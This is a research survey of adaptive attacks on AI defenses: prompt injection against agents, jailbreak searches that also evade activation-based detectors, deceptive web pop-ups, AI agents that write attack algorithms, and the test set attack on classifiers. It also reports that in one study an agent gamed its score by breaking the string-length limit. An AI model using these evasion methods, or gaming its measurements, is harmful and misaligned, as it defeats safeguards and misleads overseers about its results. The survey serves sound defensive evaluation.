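Papers use "adaptive" for two abilities. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing and training agents against prompt injection, calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if they know how the defense works and "iterative-adaptive" if they revise their input from one query to the next. An attacker can have either ability without the other, and tests from 2026 help show how much each matters.

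#### Feedback without knowledge

The attacker in AutoDojo does not know which defense is running and learns only how often an injection succeeds. Ma and colleagues give a language model a ranked list of earlier injections with their scores. The model proposes a kind of defense that would explain the scores, writes one new injection and adds its result to the list. After a few rounds, the program returns the best injection. Each injection has to work across several user requests, since an attacker who plants text in a hotel review doesn't know what the next user will ask.

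They tested ten defenses on five models. PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 49% to 71% against the same filter, using its confidence score as feedback. The models and tasks also differed, so the extra feedback may explain only part of the gap.

Of five defenses that had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero on this agent, only Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, also did so against the adaptive attack. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message says. In that case, a defense that compares actions with the user's request has little to compare them with.

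#### Ten more attempts

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. They tested two small models on 300 harmful requests. In the static test, each request got one attempt with a fixed prompt. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

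| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message. The layered defense combines this note with Spotlighting and then has the model check its own reply in a fresh context. On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting show no real difference in the static test, but with ten attempts Spotlighting fails about twice as often as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily argue a model out of treating part of its prompt as data than out of a safety duty it has been reminded of.

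They then hid the replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests to Qwen. Without the replies, it succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model, compared with 72 when it could read them, and on 41 against the layered defense, compared with 48. Neither difference is statistically significant. Most of the increase in this test therefore came from having more attempts, and apparent adaptation in a ten-attempt test may largely be the effect of repeated attempts. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model, though, and a stronger one might learn more from each refusal.

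#### Knowledge of the defense, and a better fixed test

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave attackers of web agents both abilities. Their pop-ups look like ordinary sign-in requests, permission requests or checks that the visitor is human, but the buttons lead to the attacker's page or download a file. The attacker's address appears only in the page's code. Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm produced 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. One kind works from screenshots alone, and the other also reads a list of the page's buttons and fields.

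The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked and had ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful step before any alarm went off.

| Defense | Screenshot agent, fixed pages | Screenshot agent, adapted pages | Browser agent, fixed pages | Browser agent, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
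| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard's performance dropped the most. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which the adaptive attacker could alter by changing the background.

Averaged over all the defenses, the adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. Adaptation accounts for only a small part of this figure, since the fixed pages had already succeeded 78% of the time on screenshot agents and 81% on browser agents. Most of the defenses worked no better than no defense. Several of them had cut success to nearly zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly, but a new set of fixed pages that hid the address was enough to reveal these defenses' weakness. Both kinds of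 agent ran on one open model with 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for stronger agents.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It then stopped all of the fixed attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent. In this test, the defender adapted to fixed attacks, and the detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

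#### An attacker who can see inside the model

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. They gave the attacker full access and added a second goal to the search of Zou and colleagues:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evasion}}$$

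The first term is low when the model begins to comply, and the second is low when the detector registers nothing suspicious. The weight λ sets the balance between them. HiddenDetect, for example, measures how closely the model's internal state points in a direction associated with refusing, so the second term penalizes that similarity. HiddenDetect caught 83% of jailbreaks from the ordinary search, but it caught 4% of the adapted ones on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, another open model. On Llama 2, the detection rate fell from 73% to zero for a detector called SaP and from 71% to 12% for GradSafe.

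An attack succeeds only if it gets a harmful reply from the model and evades the detector, and the paper multiplies the probabilities of the two. On Llama 2, 81% of the attacks on HiddenDetect got a harmful reply and 96% went undetected, for a combined success rate of about 78%. Against MTK, the paper's own detector, the combined rate was 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna.

MTK's better result needs independent testing. MTK ranks a prompt's nearest neighbors among stored examples at each layer of the network, and ranks have no useful gradient, so the attack had to follow a smooth substitute. Image defenses with masked gradients looked strong under the same conditions until researchers found a better substitute or searched without gradients.

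### Where adaptation gained little

Several 2026 papers report much smaller gains from adapting the attack, mostly on newer commercial models. Hand-designed adaptive injections in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks on such models currently lag behind the defenses. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains a model to jailbreak others over several turns of conversation. In its tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted every attack that didn't involve training the attacker.

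In Nasr and colleagues' tests on GPT-5 Mini, a fixed attack failed, but a longer automated search succeeded three times in four. The failure of a few hand-written variants is therefore weak evidence that a search with hundreds of queries would also fail.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a broader campaign against three Anthropic models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. Fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Yet against each model, some other kind of automated attack succeeded at least 10% of the time, and the campaign produced between 620 and 1,315 confirmed harmful replies per model. Success rates differed more between the weaker and stronger models under persuasive prompts than under adaptive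 search. Like the web-agent results, this suggests that the kind of attack can matter as much as whether it adapts.

Developers who run adaptive tests on their own defenses also report small increases in attack success. *ARGUS* (2026), which traces where an agent's instructions come from, gave its attackers the full design, all the prompts and the reasons for earlier rejections. On four of the routes by which injected text could reach the agent, success rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and on two it fell. Like CaMeL and Progent, ARGUS limits what injected text can cause an agent to do, and such designs have held up better than filters. But knowing more can't make the best available attack worse, so the falls suggest that the attackers hadn't finished searching.

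### Attacks written by AI

Designing a new attack for each defense takes expert time, which is one reason developers use fixed lists of attacks instead. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this work. The model gets the code of an image defense, and usually the paper too, and must produce altered images that bring accuracy below half its original level. The benchmark has 51 defenses taken from researchers' own code and 24 that experts rewrote as exercises.

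Early in 2025, Carlini and colleagues split the task into steps and recorded where the agents got stuck. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. When a defense had masked gradients, the agents never found the right fix. One agent wrapped the troublesome step in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient, which let the software run but was useless for the attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

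In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus 4 broke 30%, though the two models, both now old, were nearly equal on the exercises.

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write new attack algorithms. An agent started with the code and results of more than thirty published methods for finding adversarial strings. It wrote a variant, ran it on a fixed computing budget, studied the result and repeated this about a hundred times. On a safety filter released by OpenAI, the best variant succeeded on 80% of test requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Against MetaSecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model, the agents' algorithms reached a 100% success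 rate, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

The agents had developed their algorithms on other models, with random target words, so the algorithms used on MetaSecAlign were not adapted to the defense. They did adapt each attack string to the defended model by following its gradients. This required white-box access, which an attacker targeting a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

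Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with a single published method, its lowest loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the whole library. One agent also ran out of real improvements and began to game the measurement by lengthening the string beyond the limit and trying many random starting points. Its score improved, but the attack did not work any better on new requests. A tester who hands the work to an agent therefore needs a separate set of test cases and somebody to check what the agent did.

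*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least survive this kind of automated attack. This is a reasonable minimum, because a defense that fails is certainly not robust. Survival is weaker evidence, since it may only reflect the limits of the agents available at the time.

### Objections to adaptive testing

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. One objection is that no real attacker has unlimited computing power. They accept that cryptography also relies on this limit, but breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can provide, so it offers protection that a defense broken in a day on a rented cluster does not.

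By their own figures, the search seldom needed many queries. When it succeeded against a defense, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their ten-attempt attacks on one consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per request. The objection is stronger for the reinforcement-learning attacks, which needed a model without safety training and many sessions per example.

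The effort an attack takes still matters to anyone deploying a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says the team broke one model in about ten minutes and another, released six months later, in over seven hours. A yes-or-no test would count both as broken, but seven hours of expert work will deter many people. Unlike replaying a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive test can show this difference if it reports effort along with the success rate.

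A second complaint is that adaptive tests are hard to reproduce. Ma and colleagues raise it about *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose attacks often involved a person, and they offer AutoDojo as an automated alternative. *APEX* (2026), a paper about checking an agent's actions before they run, used GPT-5.4 with AutoDojo and two similar tools to generate attacks separately for each defense. Automated attacks still vary from run to run. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attacks with a new random seed, about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome, although the totals stayed at 72 and 48 out of 100.

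Anyone with access to the same system can easily confirm a successful attack by submitting the input, even if the search that found it is not repeatable. Reproducibility is a bigger problem for claims that a defense survived, because readers have to trust that the search was a good one. Publishing the successful attacks doesn't replace a new search. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once against Llama behind the same defense.

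The third objection is that most attackers are unsophisticated and use attacks like those on fixed lists. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found about real attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having because they stop some crude and opportunistic attempts. A fixed list is also an easy way to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. A developer who claims only that a product stops known attacks can support that claim by testing the product on a list of them.

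The claim applies less widely than it seems to, though, because crude attackers can now buy better tools. AutoDojo's attacker needs only somewhere to post text, a way to count successes and paid access to a language model. A fixed list of prompts can also mislead a buyer who cares only about casual misuse, since a casual user can retry. On Llama, Spotlighting was one point ahead of the self-reminder on the fixed prompts but fifteen points behind after ten attempts.

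## What can an attacker do with one repeated mistake?

In the test set attack, an attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keeps resending that input instead of looking for a new mistake. The attacker only needs to see the model's answers and recognize a wrong one.

Gilmer and colleagues use the name for an even simpler attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the model gets the random starting point wrong. Goodfellow described the version with repetition in his 2018 lecture and worked out its effect on a classifier's error rate in his 2019 research agenda.

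### How the error rate climbs

Suppose a classifier errs on a share r of ordinary inputs, and the attacker can send m inputs in total. Goodfellow takes r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. On average, the attacker needs 1/r = 50 queries to find a mistake. Resending it 9,950 times brings the total error rate to 99.51%, counting the original mistake. For the general case he gives the formula

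$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

This leaves out the original mistake, so it gives 99.50% for the same example. For any r above zero, the result approaches 100% as m grows. This is why he argues against relying on a lower average error. A more accurate classifier delays the attacker, but it fails almost as badly if it stays in use long enough.

The formula assumes the waiting time always equals its mean. This approximation is fine when the mean is short compared with m but inaccurate when the two are similar, because lucky attackers find a mistake early and cause thousands of errors, while unlucky ones cannot cause fewer than zero.

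To get the exact expectation, take the queries one at a time. Query i produces an error if the attacker has found a mistake by then, including on query i itself. The classifier gets i ordinary inputs in a row right with probability (1−r)^i, so the chance of an error on query i is 1−(1−r)^i. Averaging over all m queries gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error rate}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-(1-r)^i\big) = 1-\frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{rm}$$

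The table compares the two formulas for m = 10,000.

| Error rate on ordinary inputs (r) | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expected error rate | Chance of finding any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.50% | 99.51% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 90.00% | 90.01% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.001% | −900% | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The difference changes the standard a defender has to meet. Holding the expected error rate under attack to 5% takes an r near 10⁻⁵, or about one mistake in 97,000 ordinary inputs. Goodfellow estimates that an r of roughly 10⁻⁴ would be enough, but at that r the expected error rate is about 37%. The 5% is an average across attackers. About nine in ten find no mistake, while the tenth finds one roughly halfway through and repeats it until the queries run out.

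The correction strengthens his conclusion, because he doubts that classifiers can reach an error rate of even 10⁻⁴ on many tasks. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would make some errors, and the rate at which it makes them is called the Bayes error rate. He knows of no good way to estimate this rate for CIFAR-10, but thinks it reasonable to believe that the rate is well above 10⁻⁴ for many tasks, and that no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure on them. Letting the classifier decline to classify some inputs lowers r, but the same calculation applies unless r is exactly zero.

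In practice, m depends on rate limits, the price of a query and how soon the developer replaces the model. If the developer replaces it, the attacker has to start again unless the new model makes the same mistake.

The error rate also counts every copy as a separate error, but extra copies don't always do more harm. A spammer benefits from each copy that gets through, since each reaches another person. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot needs only one good answer, so the last column of the table matters more in that case.

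### Why robust training leaves the attack open

Adversarial training makes a classifier answer correctly on altered versions of more test images, but it usually also increases the number of unaltered images the classifier gets wrong. An attacker needs only one of these. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images, compared with 0.56% for the best undefended models. An attacker would need about 16 queries on average to find a mistake by the robust model and about 179 to find one by an undefended model. If the attacker repeats that mistake for the rest of 10,000 queries, the expected error rates are 99.85% for the robust model and 98.22% for the undefended one.

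A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to a given image within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct. If the classifier labels a photograph of a frog "cat", a certificate for that photograph guarantees the same wrong answer for every copy altered within that limit. This gives the attacker a huge number of different inputs that cause the same mistake, which would help against a defense that blocks only exact duplicates.

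Goodfellow still considers both methods useful for inputs that differ from the training data. He expects a full solution to handle altered and repeated inputs, and thinks it will have to include a model that keeps changing during deployment. Such models were the subject of his invited talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (Goodfellow, 2019).

### Targeted attacks and offline searches

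An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer has to wait longer. Goodfellow models this roughly by dividing r by the number of classes. With ten classes and r = 0.02, the average wait grows from 50 queries to 500, and the expected error rate over 10,000 queries falls from 99.51% to about 95%. With the same r and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the expected error rate falls to about 9%.

He still thinks it is feasible to find targeted mistakes in ImageNet's test set. Classifiers often err on more than 2% of ImageNet images, and they confuse similar classes far more often than unrelated ones, so some targets are much easier than the division suggests. In speech recognition, the output is a whole sentence, so waiting for one chosen sentence to appear by accident is hopeless even without a defense. He concedes that the attack is much less interesting when the attacker needs a specific error.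 A jailbreak falls in between because the attacker wants particular information, but many differently worded replies would contain it.

With white-box access, an attacker can run a private copy of the model until it makes a suitable mistake, and then the first live query works. Against a fixed, deterministic model, the error rate is 100% from the start, however small r is, provided the attacker can find a mistake at all. Limits on live queries don't slow this search. Targeted attackers gain the most, because a long search takes only computing time.

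### When can an attacker afford to search?

Goodfellow describes two deployments in which the same error rate would mean very different things.

A guard at the entrance to a secure building photographs each visitor, and face-recognition software returns a name. An intruder arrives in glasses with patterned frames designed to make the software misidentify the wearer as someone with access. If the glasses fail, the guard may arrest the intruder, and each return in different glasses adds to the risk. The average error rate is useful here because it estimates the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If that share is low, few will risk trying.

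If the intruders can test the glasses in private, however, they can look for a person and a pair of glasses that reliably work before anyone approaches the gate. They might buy a copy of the software, or build a substitute model and rely on the real system making the same mistakes. A low error rate still makes it harder to recruit someone with both the right face and the right skills, but Goodfellow calls this a mitigating factor, not a complete defense.

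Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an intruder would choose glasses. The guard might compare the visitor with the picture the software returns, and a high-quality prosthetic disguise could fool both the guard and the software.

A detector of synthetic media is much easier to exploit than the gate. Suppose it is right about 99% of real images and 99% of fakes. An attacker who wants to damage a political cause can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. With a 1% chance per image, 300 uploads give a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker then spreads that image widely, and it is more credible than it would have been with no detector, because the detector has classified it as real. Many different pictures would serve the attacker's purpose, whereas the intruder at the gate has to start from a real person's face.

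Goodfellow limits this example to the short term. He expects that generators with enough data and computing power will produce fakes that are statistically identical to real images. No detector could then do better than chance by looking at content alone. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on real media may be more useful.

A short calculation connects the two deployments. Let each attempt succeed with probability r, and let each failure end the attack with probability a, through an arrest or a permanent ban. The attacker's overall chance of success, s, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, staying free and succeeding later:

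$$s = r + (1-r)(1-a)\,s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{r}{r + a(1-r)}$$

If every failure ends the attack, s equals r, so the attacker's chance of success is the average error rate. If failures carry no risk, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually for any r above zero. With r = 1%, an intruder who faces a 50% risk of arrest per failure has about a 2% chance of getting in, while a forger who faces a 0.1% risk per failed upload has a 91% chance of success. The calculation assumes that each attempt has a fresh chance of working, which overstates the chances of an intruder whose face stays the same.

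People already probe classifiers for mistakes when there is no penalty for trying. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Successful inputs included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The posts show that people who presumably had no special training in machine learning can find mistakes, but not how many inputs the app classified correctly first.

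### Does worse test error always mean worse security?

Gilmer and colleagues recommend the test set attack as a quick check on the rules a research paper sets for attackers. Every defense they surveyed made some errors on its test set, so all of them were vulnerable unless the rules forbade the attack. Many made more errors than an undefended model, which made them more vulnerable to it. Gilmer and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole space of possible inputs and argue that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of that space should be easier to attack.

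In his separate subsection, Goodfellow replies that the volume of image space that errors occupy is usually irrelevant. His example is the single-step gradient attack, which turns each photograph into one specific altered copy. These copies occupy no volume, just as scattered points on a page have no area. Yet an undefended model gets most of them wrong, and anyone who knows the method can produce them. For security, he would ask whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and repeatable by an attacker.

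In his lecture, Goodfellow says that when two models have the same volume of errors, the better one is less confident when it is wrong, makes mistakes that are less valuable to an attacker, and is harder to reverse-engineer by sending it queries.

For the test set attack, the disagreement is about how many queries the attacker gets. The expected error rate always rises with r, so a defense that increases test error never makes this attack harder. The effect is tiny with 10,000 queries, since the robust CIFAR-10 leader and the undefended models both have expected error rates above 98%. With ten queries, choosing the more accurate model would make a real difference, because the expected error rate would be about 3% for an undefended model and 29% for the robust one.

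Gilmer and colleagues also cite an earlier result that gives each side some support. Researchers proved that test error on an artificial dataset with many dimensions is closely linked to the size of the smallest harmful change. Defenders could make a model more robust to small changes only by greatly reducing its test error, which supports the main text. But a powerful attacker could reliably find errors even when the test error was below 10⁻⁸, so a very low test error did not protect the model from such an attacker. Nobody had shown that the same link holds for real image datasets.

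### Later tests of the argument

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make the same argument without citing Goodfellow's agenda and test it on eight handwritten lowercase letters. For each letter, their simulated spammer picked the first unused example that a classifier misread, then made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 levels out of 256.

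A classifier trained with SelectiveNet, a leading method at the time for classifiers that can decline to answer, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the attack data. The second figure presumably covers only the near-copies, since half of the full test set was ordinary letters. The classifier declined to answer 24% of the time on the attack data, hardly more than the 21% on ordinary letters. Each near-copy looked normal individually, and only the large number of them was suspicious.

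Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that waits for a whole batch of inputs. It trains a classifier, then searches for alternatives that agree with it on the training data but disagree on much of the batch, and declines to answer wherever they disagree. The true labeling rule agrees with the classifier on the training data. If the classifier still made many errors on the batch, the true rule would therefore be one of the alternatives that the search is looking for, and the algorithm would keep going. With n training examples and n test inputs, two rates are each at most about

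$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}$$

The bound applies to both the error rate on the batch and the share of ordinary inputs that the algorithm declines to answer. It depends on d, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and a million examples, the bound is about 2%. It holds even if a white-box attacker chooses the entire batch, but it assumes that the family contains the true rule. A system that has to answer immediately can use the method only afterwards.

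A later theory paper, *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026), gives an algorithm that doesn't need a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker can insert any others they like. The algorithm can decline to answer, and it is not penalized for declining an inserted input. It learns from each correct label, and under certain conditions on the family of classifiers, its error rate approaches that of the best classifier in the family, whereas a fixed model under the test set attack gets worse over time.

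Even with this improvement, for some very simple families any algorithm must either make on the order of √T errors in T rounds or decline on the order of √T ordinary inputs. The main version of the algorithm also needs the correct label after every round, which few deployed systems receive.

Go programs are a more realistic test of whether good average performance limits what a repeatable exploit can do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to make a blunder and lose a large ring of stones.

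An earlier version of the adversary had tricked KataGo into passing too soon when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a fixed rule, repeated the training and found the ring attack. The attacker repeats a strategy rather than an identical input, and finding that strategy took a training run instead of a few random tries. The result still supports Goodfellow's view that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how rarely the model errs in ordinary use.

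*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied how the risk from the most dangerous prompt grows with the number of prompts. A developer may test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before it answers billions a day. If a share q of prompts are above some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts is above it is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ, a formula also used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). With q = 10⁻⁴, a test of 100 prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, and a test of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

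A model can reply differently to the same prompt, so Jones and colleagues measured risk as the probability p that a prompt produces the unwanted content. For the riskiest of n prompts, they found that −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to larger n. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

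Another language model wrote these prompts without learning from the replies, so the forecasts apply to attackers who try many prompts but don't adapt. They may understate what an attacker can do by finding a promising prompt and using all the remaining queries on it, even without writing a better one.

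## Does randomness help against an attacker who keeps trying?

Resending a known mistake works every time only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A randomized defense, such as one that adds fresh noise to each image before classifying it, may correctly classify an image it got wrong before. Two papers seem to disagree about whether this helps because they consider different attackers. Goodfellow argues that randomness reduces the attacker's gain from repetition but doesn't remove it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness makes repetition more effective.

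### One success or a steady stream

Goodfellow's attacker wants as many errors as possible. Suppose that on some input x, the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct answer has a probability below 1/2, and the probability of an error, r_x, is above 1/2. If the attacker keeps resending x, more than half of the answers will be wrong in the long run.

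A deterministic model would be wrong every time at such an input, so randomness can at best halve the error rate there. It may help much less, since a randomized model can still give the wrong answer 99% of the time. Even a model whose most probable answer is always correct can err more than half the time. With ten classes, the correct answer could be the most probable one at only 20%, which leaves an error rate of 80%.

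Randomness does make the search harder, because a single error may be a fluke. The attacker has to estimate an error rate for each input and decide when to stop looking for a better input. With white-box access, they can do this on a private copy of the model. Randomness hinders attackers more when they need one particular wrong answer. The most probable of k answers may have a probability barely above 1/k, so even if the attack makes the chosen answer the most probable, a ten-class model might give it only slightly more than 10% of the time.

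The attacker in Lucas and colleagues' paper needs only one error and resends the same input until it comes. They call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each independent try, it survives N tries with probability p^N, so

$$P(\text{at least one error in } N \text{ tries}) = 1 - p^N$$

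For p = 0.95 and N = 20, p^N is about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of success. If the defender instead draws the noise once and reuses it for every query, resending the same input gives the same result.

Lucas and colleagues state the comparison as p^N ≤ q, where q is the probability that the fixed-noise version is correct. They present this as true for every input, but it holds only on average. Once the noise is fixed, q is either 0 or 1 for a given image. If the noise happens to cause an error on that image, q is 0, and the randomized version is safer because it has a 36% chance of surviving twenty tries. Averaged over images and over the initial choice of noise, the two versions are equally accurate on the first try, so

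$$\mathbb{E}[p^N] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[q]$$

Comparing two models that both err on 5% of separately chosen inputs shows how this fits with Goodfellow's argument. Model A is always wrong on the same 5% of inputs and always right on the rest. Model B has a 5% chance of being wrong each time it is given any input.

| What the attacker wants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One error within 20 tries on a given input | 5% | 64% |
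| One error within 20 tries, with a new input each time | 64% | 64% |
| A steady stream of errors on any input | 100% of queries, once a bad input is found | 5% of queries |

Model A is safer if the attacker needs one success on a given input, such as a particular banned picture that has to pass a filter. Model B is safer if the attacker can use any input and wants to keep causing errors, as a spammer does. If the attacker needs only one success and can switch inputs freely, the models are equally safe.

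Most randomized classifiers fall between these extremes, with some inputs riskier than others. A defender can move a model closer to A by classifying several noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. This lowers the error rate on inputs the model usually gets right but raises it on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the model classifies each copy of an image correctly 95% of the time. A vote over five copies is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the attacker's chance of success within twenty tries falls from 64% to about 2%. But if the model classifies each copy correctly only 40% of the time, the vote raises the error rate from 60% to 68%.

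### Taking the randomness out

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three randomized defenses become weaker when the noise is fixed.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them and takes a vote. One study compared it with a version that reuses the same noise on every try. The study classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version became less accurate than the fixed-noise version, even with the 100 copies per vote used in the original design. When both were attacked with projected gradient descent, they were equally robust from about five copies per vote, so the protection against this attack came from the voting and not from the unpredictability. However, the proof that makes randomized smoothing a certified defense requires fresh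 noise, so it doesn't cover the fixed-noise version.

The second defense adds noise to an image and then adjusts the pixels step by step to make the image more plausible, as scored by an energy-based model. Its random and fixed versions were almost equally robust.

This comparison depends on the strength of the attack. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, studied another energy-based defense, which adjusts each image 1,500 times. Earlier testers had approximated its gradients because exact ones took too much memory. Du and colleagues computed exact gradients with less memory by recomputing the steps as needed. On a version of the defense with smooth gradients, accuracy was 49.8% against attacks using the usual approximation and 6.08% against attacks using exact gradients. Two versions of a defense can therefore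 look equally robust under a weak attack even if a better attack would break both.

Lucas and colleagues also object to randomness because it makes defenses harder to test. With a deterministic defense, a tester can take a low-dimensional slice through the space of permitted changes and try every point on a grid. They tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defense known to mask its gradients, in this way. The grid search found 95% of the images that any of their searches had shown to be vulnerable, while a single gradient search found 63%. On an undefended model, the single gradient search found 92%. A gap like the one between the grid and gradient searches on the defended model suggests that the defense is causing the gradient search to miss errors.

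They accept that randomness helps against black-box attackers who search by sending queries, since noise in the answers makes it harder to tell which changes helped. They advise against randomness mainly for defenses that face white-box attacks.

### Does DiffPure need its randomness?

The third defense, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to do this step by step. The attacker's changes are supposed to disappear along with the noise before the classifier sees the image.

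Lucas and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack. It was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Since one fixed pattern gave 76% of the accuracy that fresh noise did, they conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the noise removal.

The 67% figure fits that conclusion but not the paper's broader claim that making a defense deterministic leaves it just as robust, since fixing the noise raised the error rate from 12% to 33%. The quick recovery with two or three patterns is also suspicious, because an attacker who knows the patterns could target all of them at once. More likely, the changing noise disrupted an attack that was following one gradient, in which case the 83% and 88% figures would partly reflect a weak attack.

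The original paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but stronger attacks reduced that figure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) all reported about 46%. Du and colleagues lowered it to 42.75% with an attack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step, so that it works for many noise patterns.

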